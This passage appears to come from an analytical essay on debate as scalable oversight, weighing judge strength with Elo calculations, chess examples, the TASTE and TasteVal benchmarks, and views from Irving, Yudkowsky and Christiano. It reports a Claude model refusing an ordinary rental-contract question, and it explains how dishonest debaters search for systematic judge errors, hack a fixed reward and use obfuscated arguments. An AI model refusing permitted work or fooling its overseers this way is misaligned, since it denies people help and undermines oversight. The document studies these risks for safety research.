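The readers in that chess debate had ratings hundreds of points apart, but all chose the weaker move. This is weak evidence because it comes from one badly chosen position, but differences between judges might stop mattering once the debaters are much stronger than all of them. For winning games, the Elo model can be used to calculate precisely whether they do. Judging a debate is a different task, where the answer depends on how far the debaters can simplify their disagreement and what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

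### What 200 extra points buy

In the model that Engels and colleagues use, the judge's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are

odds = 10^((EG − EH)/400)

where EG is the judge's domain rating and EH is the debaters'. On the straight part of the judge's line, with a slope of 1, a judge that gains 200 points of general Elo also gains 200 domain points. This multiplies its odds by 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, however strong the debaters are. The effect on its success rate depends heavily on where it started.

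| Debaters' domain lead | Success | Success with 200 more points | Success if the judge can guess | The same with 200 more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 75% | 88% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% | 55% | 62% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 50.05% | 50.16% |

The two columns on the right use the amended formula, in which a judge that can't follow the debate is still right half the time by guessing. This raises every success rate but halves the gain from improving the judge. Under either formula, improving the judge helps very little when the debaters lead by 1,200 points. Under the ordinary formula, the judge's extra 200 points add about two successes per 1,000 debates.

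The same 200-point improvement is valuable to a judge that is already well ahead. If the judge fails 1% of the time, the improvement reduces its failure rate to 0.32%. Oversight of dangerous systems would need very low failure rates, so improving a good judge could matter more than the small change in its accuracy suggests.

Whether debaters reach a 1,200-point domain lead depends on their slope, which is how much domain Elo they gain per point of general Elo. If the slope is 1, they need 1,200 more points of general Elo. If it is zero, as the fitted lines for Debate suggest, they never reach that lead, and a judge at 50% rises to 76% whether the debaters are 100 or 2,000 points ahead in general Elo.

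However, a slope too small to notice in the experiments could matter over such a distance. For example, the true slope could be 0.17, which is consistent with the Debate data. If the debaters then gained 2,000 general points, a judge that had been right 75% of the time would be right only 30% of the time. If the judge also gained 200 points, it would be right 57% of the time. Under the guessing formula, it would be right 56% of the time without the extra points and 65% with them. In this case, a stronger judge would still matter even though the debaters are far outside the tested range.

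Gaining 200 points of general ability doesn't help a judge on the lower plateau unless it carries the judge past the minimum level. If that minimum is 150 points away, only the last 50 points count, and the odds of successful oversight rise by a third. On the upper plateau, more general ability has no effect, so if the debaters' line keeps rising, only a better oversight method or training specific to judging could help.

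Tiny gains in accuracy might still add up if developers pool many verdicts on the same question. When a judge is right with probability 1/2 + e and its errors are independent, a majority of n verdicts is right about 95% of the time if

n = (1.645/2e)²

For the judge facing a 1,200-point lead, n is about 2.7 million. If the judge were 200 points stronger, n would be about 270,000. So a judge barely better than chance can still be useful in principle, and improving it could cut the number of judgments that need to be pooled by a factor of ten. But the calculation fails if the judge makes the same mistake every time, and training a debater against a judge tends to produce such repeated mistakes.

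### Two chess players against an engine

Chess shows how small these numbers can get. Assume for simplicity that one standard deviation of skill among players is 200 rating points. A player rated 2100 is then three standard deviations better than one rated 1500. If the real spread is wider, the two players are fewer standard deviations apart, but the results below depend only on their ratings.

The Elo formula predicts that, against an engine rated 3600, the weaker player would score one point in about 178,000 games and the stronger player one point in about 5,600, counting a draw as half a point. The stronger player's odds are 32 times better, but the expected difference over 100 games is less than 0.02 points. These figures are doubtful, because engines get their ratings mostly from games against other engines, and nobody has checked the formula across a gap of 2,100 points.

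Now suppose two engines recommend different moves and the player only has to choose between them. Guessing would be right half the time, and each engine can show the player the best reply to the other's move. A player who recognises the better move 95% of the time with this help is a good judge. But if winning a game took 40 such choices without an error, the same player would win only 13% of the time, even with help that a real opponent would not give.

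The Lebanese experiment by Bouacida and colleagues gives some support for this distinction. Stronger and weaker participants would have scored almost the same in games against the master who gave the advice, but in the judging task the higher-rated half finished about 8 percentage points ahead after hearing the same advice.

How much a judge's skill matters depends on the size of the disagreement left at the end of the debate. Suppose the 1500 player can reliably follow two moves ahead and the 2100 player can follow five. If the engines can always narrow their dispute to something that happens within four moves, the stronger player judges correctly no matter how strong the engines are, while the weaker player may have to guess. The three standard deviations between the players are decisive in this case, but three more would add nothing. If the engines disagree about a slight advantage that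 becomes visible only 20 moves later, both players have to guess.

Stronger debaters make the judge's task harder only if their disagreements become harder to simplify. In the complexity theorem by Irving and colleagues, the judge always ends up with a claim small enough to check. Chess has no such guarantee, because an engine may choose a move for reasons that it can't reduce to a short sequence of moves.

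Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a judge who follows a sequence of moves to checkmate knows the result for certain. No such rules settle a dispute about whether an AI system is safe. The engines in this example also try to find good moves, whereas a debater trained to win will look for arguments that convince the judge, whether or not they are right.

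### Does general ability become judging ability?

The calculations with a slope of 1 assume that a more capable judge is a better judge. This was roughly true on three of the four datasets in the Elo experiments, where most questions had short answers. It is much less clear for open-ended work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a task close to what an overseer of AI research would have to do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. A model reads both proposals and estimates which one the researchers preferred.

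The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on close to 50%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

The plateau model predicts a flat result like this for judges below the minimum level, but 92 pairs are too few to establish that the result is flat. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a model with a true score of 65% could look much like one with a true score of 55%.

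The models' mistakes also don't look entirely random. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, far fewer than guessing would give. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models comparing answers to the same question put too much weight on how directly each proposal answers it. With such a model as judge, a debater could learn to win by writing proposals that match the question closely.

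A more basic problem is that the answer key records researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced better research. Agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed the proposals and only judgments made with strong confidence were kept. Agreement was measured between researchers from different discussion pairs, so persuasion within a pair can't be the whole explanation. But researchers can agree more often without being right more often, and a model might disagree with them for good reasons.

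General ability has brought much clearer gains when models can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently 20 models chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the models' final scores showed no such acceleration.

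The two benchmarks tested different models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in feedback is probably important. In *TasteVal*, the model learns from a failed experiment that its idea was wrong, while in *TASTE* it has to reach a verdict from the text alone. A judge that can run its own tests may therefore gain more from general ability than one that only reads arguments, as the judges in most debate experiments have done.

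### Mistakes that a debater can look for

A judge's random errors partly cancel out when many verdicts are averaged. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes for each solution in their 2026 training experiments, but if a certain kind of false proof convinces the judge every time, eight votes are no better than one. A strong debater can search for these systematic errors.

A simple calculation shows what a better judge is worth in this situation. Suppose a dishonest debater can try k different arguments in private, and each has a small independent chance f of triggering an error in the judge. The chance that at least one works is

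1 − (1 − f)^k

| Arguments the debater can try | Judge with f = 1% | Judge with f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

The better judge makes a large difference against a debater that tries 100 arguments, but almost none against one that tries 5,000. If the judge's error rate falls tenfold, the debater needs about ten times as many attempts to fool it, which might be a serious obstacle for one system and a trivial one for another. Training reduces the benefit of a better judge further if the debater learns a general trick and no longer needs to search on each question.

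Irving made a similar point about Go in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, once an amateur of about 1-dan strength, noticed the same effect in his own play after too many games against weak opponents. He expects that a system trained for long enough on any reward of limited strength will learn to score well on the reward and become worse at the real task.

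The risk that debaters will exploit a judge's errors is a strong argument against relying on a fixed judge. The argument is weaker in debate because both sides can exploit many of the same errors, and a bias helps the dishonest debater only if the honest one can't use it equally well. If the judge favors long arguments, for example, both debaters can write long ones. If it favors whichever argument comes first, the experimenters can swap the order.

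The honest debater can also expose the trick. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, a judge with an f of 1% performs like one with an f of 0.1%.

The opponent's reply works less well when the judge's error is a false belief about the subject itself, because that belief may make the correction sound wrong. This may be why debate left some weak judges below 50% on expert questions. A better judge holds fewer false beliefs and may recognise a good correction more often, so the judge's ability still matters here even if the debaters are far ahead.

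### When neither debater can find the flaw

Improving the judge doesn't help much with obfuscated arguments, which are long, complicated arguments that sound plausible but contain a mistake somewhere. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, found dishonest debaters using them in experiments where people debated the answers to physics problems. She fixed several other weaknesses in the debate rules but couldn't fix this one. The honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't find it, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody had pointed it out if it existed.

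Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If the honest debater can challenge only one step, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Even a judge that never makes a mistake about a step it is shown will then catch the flaw only 1% of the time, so making the judge better at checking single steps can't raise the rate above 1%.

The judge cannot tell sound arguments of this kind from flawed ones, so if it refused to believe any of them, it would reject the sound ones too. A judge that knows the subject well might still help by recognising that a conclusion is false without finding the faulty step. This depends on the judge's independent knowledge, which is likely to be scarce on questions far beyond human ability.

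Stronger debaters may not solve the problem. They will presumably find flaws that people can't, but they can also produce more complicated arguments. In the interview, Irving stressed that a superintelligent system would still have limits and might be better at producing evidence for a claim than at finding the decisive evidence against it. He expects the problem to affect other forms of scalable oversight too, including methods in which models supervise themselves according to written principles. A different protocol might avoid it, but he said nobody has a good solution yet.

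Experiments with short questions and one to three rounds of debate can easily miss this problem, because their arguments seldom have enough steps to hide a flaw. Irving said that current models become less accurate after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He concluded that experiments do not yet test debate under the conditions that matter for superintelligence.

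### Gaps larger than any tested

Trends in today's models therefore can't simply be extended to superhuman ones. Irving expects a "phase shift" as systems pass human level, because all the evidence so far comes from systems that people can still supervise reasonably well. He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the researchers also trained it on poetry, it would write racist poems.

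The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but thought developers were relying too much on better generalisation. He had recently asked a Claude model an ordinary question about a rental contract, and it had refused because it mistook the request for something like a cyberattack.

Irving is nevertheless far from the most pessimistic person on this subject. In *Transcript*, LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the text of a 90-minute debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The debate took place in August 2026 at the ILIAD III conference and covered scalable oversight at length. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected superalignment, or aligning systems far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close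 neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

If Yudkowsky is right, a judge who is a few standard deviations better will probably not change the outcome, because the whole range of human ability is too low. The chess calculation illustrates this view. The best reply is that judging, unlike playing chess, may require only a fixed level of ability. If debaters can reduce a hard question to steps that a careful person can check, the size of the ability gap doesn't matter. Obfuscated arguments are the main reason to doubt that debaters can always do this. Neither side has an experiment at the relevant scale.

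Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, holds a position between these two. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. On this view, a stronger judge has real but temporary value. That value might still be great if it lets developers use AI systems safely while they look for a better method, which is roughly what Christiano hopes will happen.

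How long that value lasts depends on how developers choose their judges. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural to train each new model with the previous generation as the judge. The gap would then stay at about one generation, and nobody would ask a human or a very old model to judge a superintelligence directly. They compare their experiment to overseeing a "slightly-superhuman" system, a much more modest case than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. However, each judge must be trustworthy as well as capable, which is also a difficulty for chains of overseers.

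They also argue that debate is more likely to keep up with stronger models than other remedies for reward hacking, such as updating the reward model during training. In debate, the critic comes from the same model as the proposer, so the judge gets better help as that model improves. This is a good reason for optimism about large capability gaps, provided the judge can still use the help and the critic doesn't learn to hack the judge instead.

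Gaps between two language models may also be a poor guide to gaps between people and superhuman AI. A small model and a large one have usually learned from much of the same text and often come from the same developer. The small model may therefore understand the large one's arguments unusually well, but it may also share its mistakes. People have different weaknesses. The debates about unfamiliar science, for example, helped human judges but made some small models less accurate. A superhuman debater might also use concepts that no judge has met before, and no pairing of current models can reproduce that.

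Because of these differences, the experiments could overstate or understate how well oversight would work. People may resist tricks that work on small models, but they also tire, read slowly and can't give thousands of verdicts during training. A developer would probably need AI judges to give most of the verdicts and people to check a sample, so the weaknesses of both would matter.

Irving separates the quality of the judge from the rest of the training method with a thought experiment in which developers bring back a perfectly aligned superintelligence from the future to supervise every earlier stage of its own training. He thinks this would work, possibly even with the algorithms companies use today, which would mean that a good enough judge could solve the problem. But because the superintelligence comes last, developers have to supervise each stage with something weaker than the judge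 they would need.
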